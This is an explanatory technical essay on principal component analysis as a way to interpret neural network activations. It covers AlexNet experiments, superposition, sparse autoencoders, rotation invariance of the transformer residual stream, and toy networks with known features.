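# Principal component analysis as a way to interpret neural networks beyond vision models

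## What PCA does to activations, and what it showed in image classifiers

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method that finds the directions along which data points spread out most. Analysts in many fields use it to replace a long list of measurements with a few combined ones. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, apply it to activations, the numbers a network computes internally. They hope that the directions of greatest spread correspond to distinctions the network has learned.

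In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) reported that the principal components of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, explain a layer more completely than its individual units do, and that people find the components easier to interpret. It is far from obvious that the same holds for a language model, which has a different architecture and whose inputs people can't take in at a glance as they can a row of pictures.

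### Activations and directions

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a vector, called its activation, with one number for each neuron in the layer. A layer with d neurons therefore assigns every input a point in d-dimensional space. The most obvious way to describe this point is in the neuron basis, where each coordinate is one neuron's value and is read separately.

The point also has a coordinate along any other direction. A direction is a vector v of length 1 whose entries are fixed weights on the neurons, and the activation's coordinate along v is the weighted sum of the neurons' values. A single neuron corresponds to the direction with one weight of 1 and all others 0.

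Neurons are a convenient starting point because the network is already divided into them. But Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) pointed out in an earlier workshop paper, *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, that some neurons respond strongly to a wide range of unrelated images and that neurons rarely fire alone. If several neurons together represent a concept, someone who inspects them one at a time may miss it or misread it.

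### PCA in three steps

Suppose an investigator has collected n activations x₁, …, xₙ from one layer.

1. Centre the data. Compute the average activation μ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ and subtract it from every xᵢ, so that the cloud sits around the origin.
2. Form the covariance matrix C = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ. This is a d-by-d table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each neuron, and every other entry records how far two neurons rise and fall together.
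3. Take the eigenvectors of C, the unit vectors v for which C v = λ v. The number λ, the eigenvalue, equals the variance of the activations along v.

The principal components (PCs) are these eigenvectors, sorted from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. The first PC is the direction of greatest variance, and each later PC is the direction of greatest variance among those at right angles to all the earlier ones. Northeastern University's *Week 4*, a set of course notes on the geometry of language-model representations, describes how to get the same directions by factorising the centred data with a singular value decomposition, without building C.

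Explained variance is the share of the total variance that lies along a given set of directions. For the first k PCs it is

EV(k) = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₖ) / (sum of all d eigenvalues).

If a layer has two neurons, each with variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9, the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are 1.9 and 0.1. The first PC, which weights both neurons equally, explains 1.9/2, or 95 percent, of the variance, while either neuron alone accounts for 50 percent. The more strongly a layer's neurons are correlated, the fewer PCs it takes to explain a given share of the variance.

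The total variance is the same for any full set of perpendicular axes, so the same share can be computed for neurons by adding up the variances of the k most variable ones and dividing by the total. It is a theorem that no k mutually perpendicular directions capture more variance than the first k PCs. The neuron axes are mutually perpendicular, so the neurons' share can never be larger than the PCs' share, and an experiment can only measure the difference between them.

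PCA also uses only the activations, not labels, later layers or the network's outputs, so the network may not use a direction with high variance. The PCs depend on the inputs too, so photographs of dogs will give different PCs from photographs of many subjects.

### The residual stream of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. Each layer computes an output from the current vectors and adds it to them. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream, and according to Northeastern University it typically has 768 to 12,288 dimensions. After the last layer, one more matrix converts this vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the model's prediction of the next token.

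PCA applies to the residual stream without modification. There is now one activation per token at each layer, so the investigator must decide which tokens to collect. The comparison with neurons is less direct, because each coordinate of the residual stream is a running sum of contributions from many layers. The units most like AlexNet's neurons are inside the layers that write to the stream.

### Activation atlases

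A PC of raw images can be displayed as an image because its weights correspond to pixels, and *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* describes this technique. In a hidden layer, the weights correspond to neurons, and a person can't interpret a list of several thousand of them. Interpreting a PC of a hidden layer therefore requires a way to map activations back to images.

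Much of the method for this comes from *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019). They ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1, another image classifier, and kept one activation from a random position in each photograph. An algorithm then laid the activations out on a flat map with similar ones close together. They divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell, and synthesised an image that would produce roughly that average. They justified looking beyond individual neurons by comparing them to letters, which are enough to write English but reveal less than words do about what English expresses.

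On the map they could trace paths along which a recognisable feature changed. One ran from a few fruits to many, another from a single person to a crowd, and another from water to beach to rocky cliffs. They cautioned that they had drawn these paths after the fact, on the flat map, and did not know how the paths ran through the original space of activations. An atlas also contains only activations that the sampled photographs produced.

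PCA removes the uncertainty about the paths because a PC is a straight line in the original space, so the activations along it are known exactly. It also lets researchers examine as many dimensions as they want, while a map has only two. The results still depend on the sample.

### The AlexNet experiments

Dey and colleagues sample activations, fit a basis to them, and then show what changes along each basis vector. They take one activation vector from each ImageNet picture in their sample. In AlexNet's fully connected layers, this vector contains the activations of all the neurons. In its convolutional layers, which apply the same filters at every position of the image, it contains every filter's response at one position. They record the values before the layer's nonlinearity, which sets negative numbers to zero.

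The method fits PCA, then places a series of points along each PC between the lowest and highest coordinates that occur on it. For each point, it finds the image patches in the dataset whose activations are nearest by Euclidean distance. Each patch is the size of the region that can influence the activation. The patches are arranged in a row from one end of the PC to the other, and the viewer looks for what changes along the row. The same procedure works for a neuron, using the neuron's axis instead of the PC.

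They judge the two bases on completeness (how accurately an explanation reflects what the network does) and interpretability (whether a person can understand the explanation). They measure completeness in two ways.

In fc1, the first fully connected layer, the first 42 PCs explain 80 percent of the variance, while it takes the 2,782 most variable neurons to explain the same share. The theorem above implies that the PCs would come out ahead, but the size of the margin is a finding. If all 4,096 neurons in the layer had equal variance, it would take 3,277 of them to explain 80 percent, so the neuron basis does only a little better than an even spread. The number of PCs needed is only about one percent of the number of neurons, so the neurons' activations must be highly correlated. Measuring how much of that correlation comes from training requires null models, which are networks or data that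 lack the structure one is looking for.

The other measure is ablation, which means removing a direction or a unit from the activations to see how the network's behaviour changes. For a direction v, a common version replaces x with x − [(x − μ)·v] v, which sets the coordinate along v to its average and leaves perpendicular coordinates unchanged. Dey and colleagues removed PCs cumulatively, either from the highest variance down or from the lowest up, did the same with neurons, and tracked the share of validation images that AlexNet still classified correctly. In most layers, removing the top PCs reduced accuracy more than removing the top neurons.

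This result is better evidence than explained variance, because it involves the network's output and could have turned out differently. But removing 42 PCs from fc1 deletes 80 percent of the variance, while removing 42 neurons deletes far less. Some of the extra damage may therefore come from the amount of variance removed, regardless of direction. Deleting the same amount of variance in both cases would separate the two explanations, though it would require removing many more neurons than PCs.

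A user study with 22 participants tested interpretability. Each participant saw two versions of the row of images for a PC or a neuron, one in the correct order and one shuffled, and picked the one that showed a coherent transition from left to right. Someone who cannot tell the two apart has not understood what the dimension represents, and guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. On average, participants did better with PCs than with neurons in every layer of AlexNet. The gap was widest in conv2, an early convolutional layer, and in fc1 and fc2, the first two fully connected layers.

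Nobody has to grade a verbal description in this design, so the experimenters' expectations cannot affect the scoring. But the test is easy to pass. A participant can pass by noticing that the images get darker, without being able to say what the network responds to, and two participants can pass with different ideas of what is changing. A PC that blends two properties that tend to occur together would also score well.

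There is a subtler difficulty in how the display works. The squared distance between a patch's activation x and a point μ + t v on the line is

‖x − μ‖² − 2t (x − μ)·v + t².

For a given point the last term is the same for every patch, so the ranking depends on the patch's overall distance from the average and on the middle term, which contains its coordinate along v. If the activations vary little along v, the middle term is small, and much the same near-average patches will appear at every point of the row, so no one could put the row in order. A single neuron in a layer of thousands usually accounts for a tiny part of the variance, while a leading PC accounts for a large part by construction. The readability scores therefore probably depend partly on variance, and the display may explain some of the neurons' low scores. Dey and his co-authors chose this display because the usual alternative,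 searching for whatever activates a direction most, makes it harder to isolate the effect of one basis vector.

The project's interactive demo also lets visitors browse PCs for every block of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two deeper convolutional networks, and for ten layers of ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes images. But the variance figures, the ablations and the user study all come from AlexNet, and Dey and colleagues accordingly phrase their conclusion as advice about "networks like AlexNet". They recommend a basis that reflects how neurons work together and offer PCs as one example. They also concede that PCA is far from the ideal decomposition, since it gives a linear view of activations that may lie on curved surfaces. They point to sparse autoencoders as a way forward. These are small networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

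Other work on vision has not settled the choice of basis either. *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner) describes the choice as a matter of debate and addresses it by tracking neurons and PCs through the training of a ResNet-50. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compares neurons with dictionary methods, including sparse autoencoders, in experiments on human perception. That comparison matters more for choosing a method today than the one in AlexNet, which compared PCs only with neurons.

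### Where PCA fell short in 2020

The workshop paper tested PCA against stronger methods on a problem with a known answer. Dey and colleagues borrowed the idea of a tuning dimension from neuroscience, where it means an attribute of the stimulus that accounts for much of the variance in the activity of a group of neurons. To check whether an automatic method could recover such attributes, they built a bank of 28 Gabor filters. A Gabor filter responds to a small patch of parallel stripes that fades out at the edges, and such filters appear in the early layers of trained image classifiers. The 28 filters differed only in the frequency of the stripes, their angle, and their phase, which determines where the light and dark bands fall.

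They then fitted four methods to the bank's activations, with three and with six components, and inspected the resulting images. Non-negative matrix factorisation and locally linear embedding recovered none of the attributes. PCA recovered frequency and phase but missed angle. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions, not necessarily perpendicular, whose coordinates are statistically independent, recovered all three. A second test used the first two layers of InceptionV1 and 16 components. The true attributes were unknown in this test, so they took seven candidates from an existing hand-made catalogue of the individual neurons in those layers.

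| Source of the activations | Attributes sought | Missed by PCA | Missed by ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Gabor bank | frequency, angle, phase | angle | none |
| InceptionV1, first layer | frequency, angle, phase, four colour contrasts | frequency, green/red contrast | none |
| InceptionV1, second layer | the same seven | green/red contrast | none |

Dey and colleagues suggest that PCA may have missed the angle because it forces its components to be perpendicular. ICA is also linear, so linearity alone cannot explain the failure. The constraint matters beyond stripes, since a network can store more features than a layer has dimensions only if the features' directions are not all perpendicular, which is known as superposition. The evidence is thin, though, because the experimenters judged by eye whether a row of images showed a given attribute. They knew which attributes they were looking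 for and warned of confirmation bias themselves. A tick for ICA means that someone saw the attribute in at least one of its components.

Interpretation was also slow, at about two minutes per component, and beyond the first two layers there were no clear hypotheses to check against. Part of the difficulty came from the images, which the workshop method had to synthesise by optimisation. The later method solved this by searching for real image patches. *Studying CNN representations through activation dimensionality reduction and visualization* (Dey, 2021), the thesis that combines the two projects, describes the patch search as simple and greatly improved, and credits it with making every layer of AlexNet interpretable. The thesis and the 2025 article focus on comparing PCA with neurons, and their headline findings leave out the result in favour of ICA.

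In the workshop paper, Dey and colleagues wrote that the method might extend to language, reinforcement-learning and graph models, provided that researchers can visualise an activation by optimising an input until it reproduces that activation. This is possible with pixels, which can be adjusted by tiny amounts, but not with words. A search through stored passages, like the one used for image patches, needs no such adjustment.

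### Three claims to test separately

The AlexNet result bundles together three claims, and a network could satisfy any one of them without the others.

The coverage claim is that a small number of PCs account for most of the variance in the activations. Anyone with access to a network can check this in minutes. The top PCs always explain at least as much variance as the same number of neurons, because PCA chooses the directions that maximize it. It is still unclear whether the remaining variance matters. A property present in one input in a thousand contributes about 250 times less variance than an equally strong property present in half of them, so PCs that explain 80 percent of the variance may capture much less than 80 percent of what the network has learned.

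Only an intervention can support the claim about function, that the network relies on the leading PCs. A classifier might encode a photograph's overall brightness along a direction of very high variance and then ignore it in every later layer. The PC would look important because of its variance, but removing it would not change the classifier's output.

Calling a PC readable means claiming that people can tell what it stands for. In AlexNet, the test of this was whether people could put image patches in order. In a stricter test, people would name what changes along a PC and then predict, from the name alone, where new inputs will fall. Language models need this kind of test from the start, because shuffled sentences give a reader far fewer clues than shuffled pictures.

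## When principal components can match a network's features

In interpretability research, a feature is a property of the input that a network computes and may use, such as whether a noun is plural or how deeply a bracket is nested. A principal component coincides with a feature only if the network arranges its features in a particular way, which can be derived with a little algebra.

### The conditions for a match

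Suppose that every feature i has its own direction dᵢ, a vector of length 1, and that an input contains an amount zᵢ of it. Apart from a constant, the activation is then a sum:

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) call this picture the linear representation hypothesis in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They write that the evidence supports a weak version, in which some concepts are represented this way, but that a strong version covering all concepts is false for some models.

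If the amounts are uncorrelated and zᵢ has variance sᵢ, the covariance matrix is C = s₁d₁d₁ᵀ + … + sₘdₘdₘᵀ. Multiplying it by one of the directions gives

C dⱼ = s₁(d₁·dⱼ)d₁ + … + sₘ(dₘ·dⱼ)dₘ

When the directions are all perpendicular, every dot product is zero except dⱼ·dⱼ, which is 1, so C dⱼ = sⱼdⱼ. Each feature's direction is therefore an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue is the feature's variance. If no two features have the same variance, the eigenvector for each variance is unique up to sign, so PCA returns the feature directions in order of variance.

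*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) states a theorem about when principal components can match the features of an image model. The features must be uncorrelated, have unequal variances and lie along perpendicular directions. There also can't be more features than dimensions, because a d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions.

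Real properties are often correlated. Leemann and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that mistakes a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern, because most jack-o'-lantern photographs have dark backgrounds. If two perpendicular features have equal variance s and correlation ρ, the eigenvalues are s(1 + ρ) and s(1 − ρ), and the PCs are the sum and the difference of the two features for any nonzero ρ, however small. The PCs lie closer to the features when the variances are unequal. With variances of 4 and 1 and a correlation of 0.3, the first PC is about 11 degrees from the higher-variance feature.

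### Two features 60 degrees apart

Now keep the features independent, give both variance s, and set their directions 60 degrees apart, so that d₁·d₂ = 0.5. The formula for C dⱼ gives

C(d₁ + d₂) = 1.5s (d₁ + d₂)
C(d₁ − d₂) = 0.5s (d₁ − d₂)

The first PC points along the sum of the two directions, 30 degrees from each, and explains 1.5/2, or 75 percent, of the variance. The second points along their difference. Together they explain all of the variance, but neither one is a feature.

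For example, if the first feature is present when a sentence is a question and the second when it is formal, formal questions would lie at one end of PC1 and casual statements at the other. A reader might label PC1 "politeness" and use it to sort new sentences quite well, although the network has no politeness feature. Ablating PC1 would not expose the mistake, because it removes three quarters of each feature's variance and so harms any behaviour that depends on either feature.

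The problem persists even as the angle approaches 90 degrees. For any angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, the PCs are still the sum and difference of the two feature directions, with eigenvalues s(1 + cos θ) and s(1 − cos θ). A large gap in variance helps PCA recover only the stronger feature. If the variances are 10 and 1 at the same 60-degree angle, PC1 comes within 3 degrees of the stronger feature, but PC2 misses the weaker one by about 33 degrees because it must be perpendicular to PC1. Later PCs are therefore less trustworthy than the first, even when the estimates are perfect.

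ICA can handle this case. According to Leemann and colleagues, it requires the features to be fully independent and at most one of them to have a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, but their directions need not be perpendicular. This fits the Gabor-filter test, where ICA recovered the stripe angle that PCA missed. ICA succeeds because it uses the shape of the cloud of activations as well as its covariance. If both features were Gaussian, the cloud would be an ellipse, and no method could recover the original directions from the activations alone.

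### When two features vary equally

Even when the directions are perpendicular, PCA may not recover the features. With θ at 90 degrees, both eigenvalues equal s, and C v = s v for any combination v = a d₁ + b d₂, so every direction in the plane is an eigenvector. Any perpendicular pair in the plane then fits as well as the features do, and which pair PCA returns on real data depends on sampling noise. The plane is still well defined, provided that the other eigenvalues differ from s.

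A small experiment in *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning* (2016) shows the practical effect. Each image showed one rectangle on its left side and one on its right. Four PCs explained all of the variation, but only the ICA components were each confined to one side. In photographs of faces, the PCs seemed to mix the person's identity with glasses and lighting, while the ICA components each tended to capture one cause, though this judgement was subjective.

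*σ-PCA* (2023) describes the solution as unique, up to sign, when the variances are clearly distinct. When two eigenvalues are close, even if they are not equal, a slightly different set of texts may rotate their PCs a long way within the plane they span, so it is safer to interpret the plane than either PC.

### More features than dimensions

A language model whose residual stream has a few thousand dimensions presumably represents far more properties of text than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, it does so by giving features almost perpendicular directions. A space of d dimensions has only d exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d.

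Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn to do this. They generated artificial features, each zero most of the time and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx, then estimated x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i.

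How the network stored five features in two dimensions depended on how rare the features were. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80 percent of inputs, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90 percent, it stored all five as a pentagon.

A version of the network without the ReLU never did this. Up to constants, its training loss is

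Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The first term falls when the network represents more features. The second rises whenever two directions overlap, because one feature then looks like a faint presence of the other. For a linear network, the second cost always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature beyond the number of dimensions, and the best it can do amounts to PCA. The ReLU changes the balance by clipping negative interference to zero, and a negative bias b can remove small positive interference too. Rare features seldom occur together, so the remaining errors are cheap.

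PCA fails to separate the features in these arrangements. Five equally strong, independent features at the corners of a regular pentagon have the covariance matrix (5s/2)I, where I is the identity. Both eigenvalues are equal, so PCA returns an arbitrary pair of perpendicular directions that together explain all the variance. No two of the features are perpendicular, so at most one of these directions can lie along a feature. If two features instead point in opposite directions, a PC along their shared line would have one feature at each end, and a reader would see a smooth transition between two things that the network treats as unrelated.

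PCA finds at most d perpendicular directions in a layer with d dimensions, so if the layer has more than d features, some will not have a direction of their own. *Multi-context principal component analysis* (2026) presents a variant that does not require the directions to be perpendicular and can in principle fit more factors than variables.

Most researchers have responded with sparse autoencoders. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, approximate an activation as

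x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

with more directions dᵢ than neurons. An encoder computes each strength fᵢ(x) with a linear map followed by a ReLU, so most strengths can be exactly zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The penalty matters because, with more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations reproduce the same activation, and it favours those that use few directions.

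They applied this to a language model with a single transformer layer. One of its 512 neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on 8 billion activations, and they argue that the typical direction in the dictionary they studied most closely is interpretable.

SAEs also have serious problems. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million directions, performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. An SAE's directions also depend on the texts used to train it, and sparser descriptions are not always more readable. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear map of the original activation predicts about half of the vector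 that an SAE fails to reconstruct. They suggest that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. PCA is designed to describe such subspaces, so it may still be useful for studying what SAEs miss.

The count argument also depends on the superposition hypothesis, and Sharkey and colleagues consider it unclear whether that hypothesis is fundamentally valid or only useful in practice. If fewer than d features vary in a given dataset, the count argument does not rule out PCA, though the features' directions may still overlap.

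### Curved features

Some features need more than one dimension. Suppose a model places the months of the year evenly around a circle, so that the month at angle φ has coordinates (cos φ, sin φ). Each coordinate has variance 1/2 and their covariance is zero, so the two eigenvalues are equal. The circle needs two PCs, and their orientation is arbitrary. If the first PC points towards January, then February and December have the same coordinate on it, as do March and November. The PCs look like two puzzling properties instead of one simple cycle when they are interpreted one at a time. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama.

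A curve that keeps bending into new dimensions spreads across many more PCs. In the extreme case, a feature has K equally common values, each with its own perpendicular direction. The covariance matrix then has K − 1 equal eigenvalues, so a feature with twelve values occupies eleven PCs that each explain about 9 percent of its variance. Someone who counted PCs would conclude that the layer contained eleven features. Plotting several PCs together may reveal a gentler curve, although PCA can also produce curves that correspond to no feature.

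Engels and colleagues also mention an "onion-like" representation, found in recurrent networks trained on artificial data, that does not lie in any linear subspace. PCA may capture the variance of such a feature, but no PC or group of PCs will isolate it.

### Where the neuron axes are special

The conditions for a match are the same whichever axes describe the activations, so they don't depend on the neurons. The neurons matter when PCs are compared with them, as they were in AlexNet. That comparison means different things at different points in a transformer.

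Elhage, Hume and colleagues call a basis privileged when something in the architecture makes its axes different from other directions. A transformer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks have such a basis. Each block multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix. If that function is ReLU, it turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1). The result depends on the axes, which encourages features to align with neurons during training. They may not align, though, and superposition works against alignment.

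The residual stream has no such function acting on it directly. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that one can rotate the stream by any orthogonal matrix Q without changing what the model outputs:

1. Multiply the table of starting vectors by Q, so the stream begins in rotated form.
2. Multiply each block's input matrix by Qᵀ, which undoes the rotation before the block computes anything.
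3. Multiply each block's output matrix by Q, so that what it adds to the stream is rotated too.
4. Multiply the final matrix, which scores the vocabulary, by Qᵀ.

Between blocks, the model rescales the stream to a standard length, a step called RMSNorm. Rotation does not change length, so RMSNorm gives the same result in any rotated frame. An older version, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction where all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues fold this subtraction into neighbouring matrices so that the normalization no longer singles out a direction. They then rotate the stream onto its principal components and delete the smallest ones to shrink the model.

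In trained models, the original axes nevertheless differ somewhat from other directions. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 coordinates in its stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of these took extreme values, which a random rotation would have spread across many coordinates. Replacing LayerNorm did not remove the effect. When they trained models with random rotations between the stream and the blocks, performance stayed the same but the extreme values disappeared from the stream. They suspect the cause is Adam, the training algorithm, which scales its adjustments separately for each weight, but they do not call this conclusive.

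The preference for the original axes seems to be weak. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) matched single coordinates of 12 language models with single coordinates of other models, then repeated the matching after random rotations. The average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25. The drop appeared in every pair of models, and the original axes also matched human brain responses and linguistic properties better than rotated ones did. But they fell well short of the best rotation the researchers could find.

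*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine copies of the small model Pythia-70m, each trained from a different random start. An SAE fitted to one copy failed on another until a single rotation aligned the two, and the rotations looked uniformly random. This is compatible with the earlier result, though the two appear to conflict, because a frame can be nearly random overall and still have a slight bias that a sensitive test detects.

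In the residual stream, outperforming the individual coordinates is an easy test for PCs, because the coordinates are not much better than randomly chosen axes. A comparison with SAE directions would be more demanding. PCA also has an advantage here, because it does not depend on the arbitrary choice of basis. If the activations rotate by Q, so do the PCs, and every input keeps the same coordinates along them.

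Neurons are a more serious alternative to principal components inside an MLP, where the network acts on each neuron separately. But explained variance is a poor way to compare the two. With ReLU, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, yet the neuron's variance grows a hundredfold and may dominate PC1. Neurons in AlexNet's fully connected layers can be rescaled in the same way. Training does not choose these scales at random, so Dey and colleagues' 42-PC figure still describes the network they studied, but another network computing the same function could have given a different figure.

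### Structure in the data and structure in the model

Some interpretability researchers raise a broader objection that applies to both PCA and SAEs. Activations are transformed inputs, so they inherit patterns from the data whether or not the network uses those patterns. A method applied only to one layer's activations may describe the patterns accurately but reveal little about the network's computation.

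In the earlier example of two strongly correlated neurons, the PC describes the texts if the correlation comes from the texts and the next layer reads the neurons separately.

The computation can also create variance that the rest of the network doesn't use. Critics give the example of a layer of ten neurons that together approximate x². The next matrix uses only one direction out of ten, and nothing in the activations distinguishes that direction from the others. In a smaller example, one neuron computes ReLU(x) and another computes ReLU(−x), with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the next layer adds them to get |x|. The difference between the neurons is x, which has a larger variance than the sum, so it becomes PC1 and explains 80 percent of the variance. The network uses only the sum, which is PC2, so PC1 has no effect on the output even though it is easy to interpret.

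Defenders of activation-based methods reply that interventions can catch such errors. In this example, setting PC1 to its average would leave |x| unchanged, which shows that the network ignores PC1. This is a good answer to the objection that researchers can't tell which directions a network uses. Interventions are less helpful for finding the exact direction, because removing a direction close to the right one also changes the output, as the 60-degree example showed.

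Defenders also reply that a description can be useful without matching the network's own features. Someone who wants to know whether a model detects that a shape is red may not care whether it stores "red" or "red square". Critics answer that the neuron basis also contains all the information, and that a decomposition should make the computation easier to follow. Defenders add that weights alone can't supply meaning. Two classifiers could have identical weights and be harmless or dangerous depending on what their inputs represent, so interpreting a network requires looking at some data.

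The objection is persuasive against treating principal components as a complete explanation of a layer, but much weaker against using them to generate hypotheses to test with interventions. The critics recommend giving the method more information, such as gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activations.

### Why researchers still use PCA

Sharkey and colleagues report that dimensionality reduction methods such as PCA are no longer the main way to decompose language models, chiefly because they cannot identify more directions than there are dimensions.

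PCA requires very few decisions. An SAE needs a dictionary size and a setting for how strongly to favour sparsity, and different choices can divide the same activations differently. PCA has neither setting, so once the investigator has chosen the inputs, the answer is unique whenever the eigenvalues differ. Two groups with the same data should then obtain the same PCs and could disagree only about how to interpret them. PCA also takes little compute, since it needs only one pass over the activations and one standard calculation.

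PCA may even do better than an SAE in one of the critics' examples. Suppose a model stores colour (red or blue) and shape (square or circle) along two perpendicular directions, and later layers read each separately. An SAE with four directions tends to learn the four combinations, such as "red square", because then only one direction is active at a time. PCA does not optimize for sparsity, and it returns the colour and shape directions if the two are uncorrelated and one varies more than the other.

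An investigator can also make some of the conditions hold. A set of sentences that differ only in tense and number, with every combination equally common, contains few features, and their correlation is zero by design. Unequal variances show up in the eigenvalues. Only the angle between the two directions is outside the investigator's control, because training fixed it. An investigator with labels for both properties can measure this angle by taking the difference between the average activations of past-tense and present-tense sentences, doing the same for singular and plural, and computing the angle between the two vectors.

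## Experiments on networks whose features are known in advance

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a trained language model, so a researcher who finds a readable PC can't tell what PCA has missed. Small networks trained on artificial tasks avoid this problem because the experimenters choose which properties of the input the network has to compute. They train the network until it computes these properties correctly on new inputs, then look for the properties in the PCs. Dey and colleagues also knew the attributes of their Gabor filters, but they built the filters by hand, whereas training determines how these networks arrange their features.

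Two checks are common. Researchers can plot the activations along the leading PCs and colour each point by the value of a feature, which shows whether the feature is visible there. They can also keep only the first k PCs by replacing each activation x with

μ + [(x − μ)·v₁] v₁ + … + [(x − μ)·vₖ] vₖ

and run the rest of the network on the result. If the network still gets a feature right, the first k PCs contain what the later layers need for it.

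### An easy feature and a hard one

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a multilayer perceptron (a stack of fully connected layers) to compute two properties of a string of binary inputs, each through a separate output. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1 (their parity). Knowing three of the four gives no information about the parity, so the network has to combine all four. The remaining inputs were noise. The two properties were independent, and the trained network computed both perfectly on held-out inputs.

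They examined the last of the four hidden layers, which has 64 units. The network computes each output as a single weighted sum of these units, so the two features play the same role in this layer. A large difference in variance therefore can't mean the task depends more on one feature than the other.

To measure a feature's share of the variance, they used linear regression to predict the activations from the feature's value. For a feature that is present in a fraction p of the inputs, the share works out as

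p(1 − p) ‖m₁ − m₀‖² / (total variance)

where m₁ and m₀ are the average activations with and without the feature. The easy feature's share was over 50 percent and the hard feature's around 5 percent, according to Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, an article on what these results mean for neuroscience. Variance grows with the square of distance, so a tenfold difference in variance corresponds to only a threefold difference in the distance between m₁ and m₀. The output layer can make up for that with weights about three times as large, so the weaker feature need not be any less accurate.

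A plot of the first two PCs showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard feature. When the experimenters kept only two PCs, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly. It did no better than chance on the hard feature until they kept at least four. Removing PCs from the top down instead damaged the easy feature first.

In networks trained on the hard feature together with one, two, three or four easy ones, the hard feature separated along PC3, PC4, PC5 and PC6 respectively. Extrapolating from at most four easy features, Lampinen and colleagues think it quite likely that in a model with tens or hundreds of features, the simple ones would hide some important complex ones in any typical plot.

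PCA kept the two features separate here. They are independent and have very different variances, and the hard one appears along a later PC, much as the algebra predicts. An analysis that stops at a chosen share of the variance can miss such a feature. In AlexNet's fc1, for example, the 20 percent of variance outside the first 42 PCs could include several features as strong as the hard one.

The experimenters also checked that the network uses both directions. Adding or subtracting enough of a feature's difference vector, m₁ − m₀, flipped the network's answer about that feature on every test input without changing its answers about the other feature, except when they pushed extremely far along the hard direction. Flipping the hard feature took a smaller push, so the direction with less variance had the larger effect on the output per unit of distance.

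### Why some features take up more variance

The order of learning partly explains the gap in variance. Networks learn easy features sooner, and features learned early tend to take up more variance. When the experimenters trained the network on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still took up more variance. In the ordinary setup, the easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest.

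Another part of the gap comes from the many ways of computing a nonlinear feature. For example, a network can compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of X and Y is true, as "X or Y, and not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X". These produce different intermediate results, and a regression on the final answer leaves out most of the variance they create. Lampinen and his co-authors therefore repeated the regression with a separate label for each of the 16 possible patterns of the four parity inputs, which covers any function of those inputs. A large gap remained when the network had learned both features together, but it vanished, and in some cases slightly reversed, when the network had learned the hard one first.

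Some of the variance related to the hard feature lies along directions that don't match the parity itself. A principal component along one of them could look like noise to someone who compares it only with the final answer.

How common a feature is also affects how much variance it takes up. In another set of networks, one easy and one hard feature were present in half of the examples, and a second such pair in a tenth. The rare features took up less variance, although the networks computed all four perfectly. Some of this difference is arithmetic, because a binary feature present in a fraction p of examples has variance p(1 − p), which is about a third as large when p is 0.1 as when it is 0.5.

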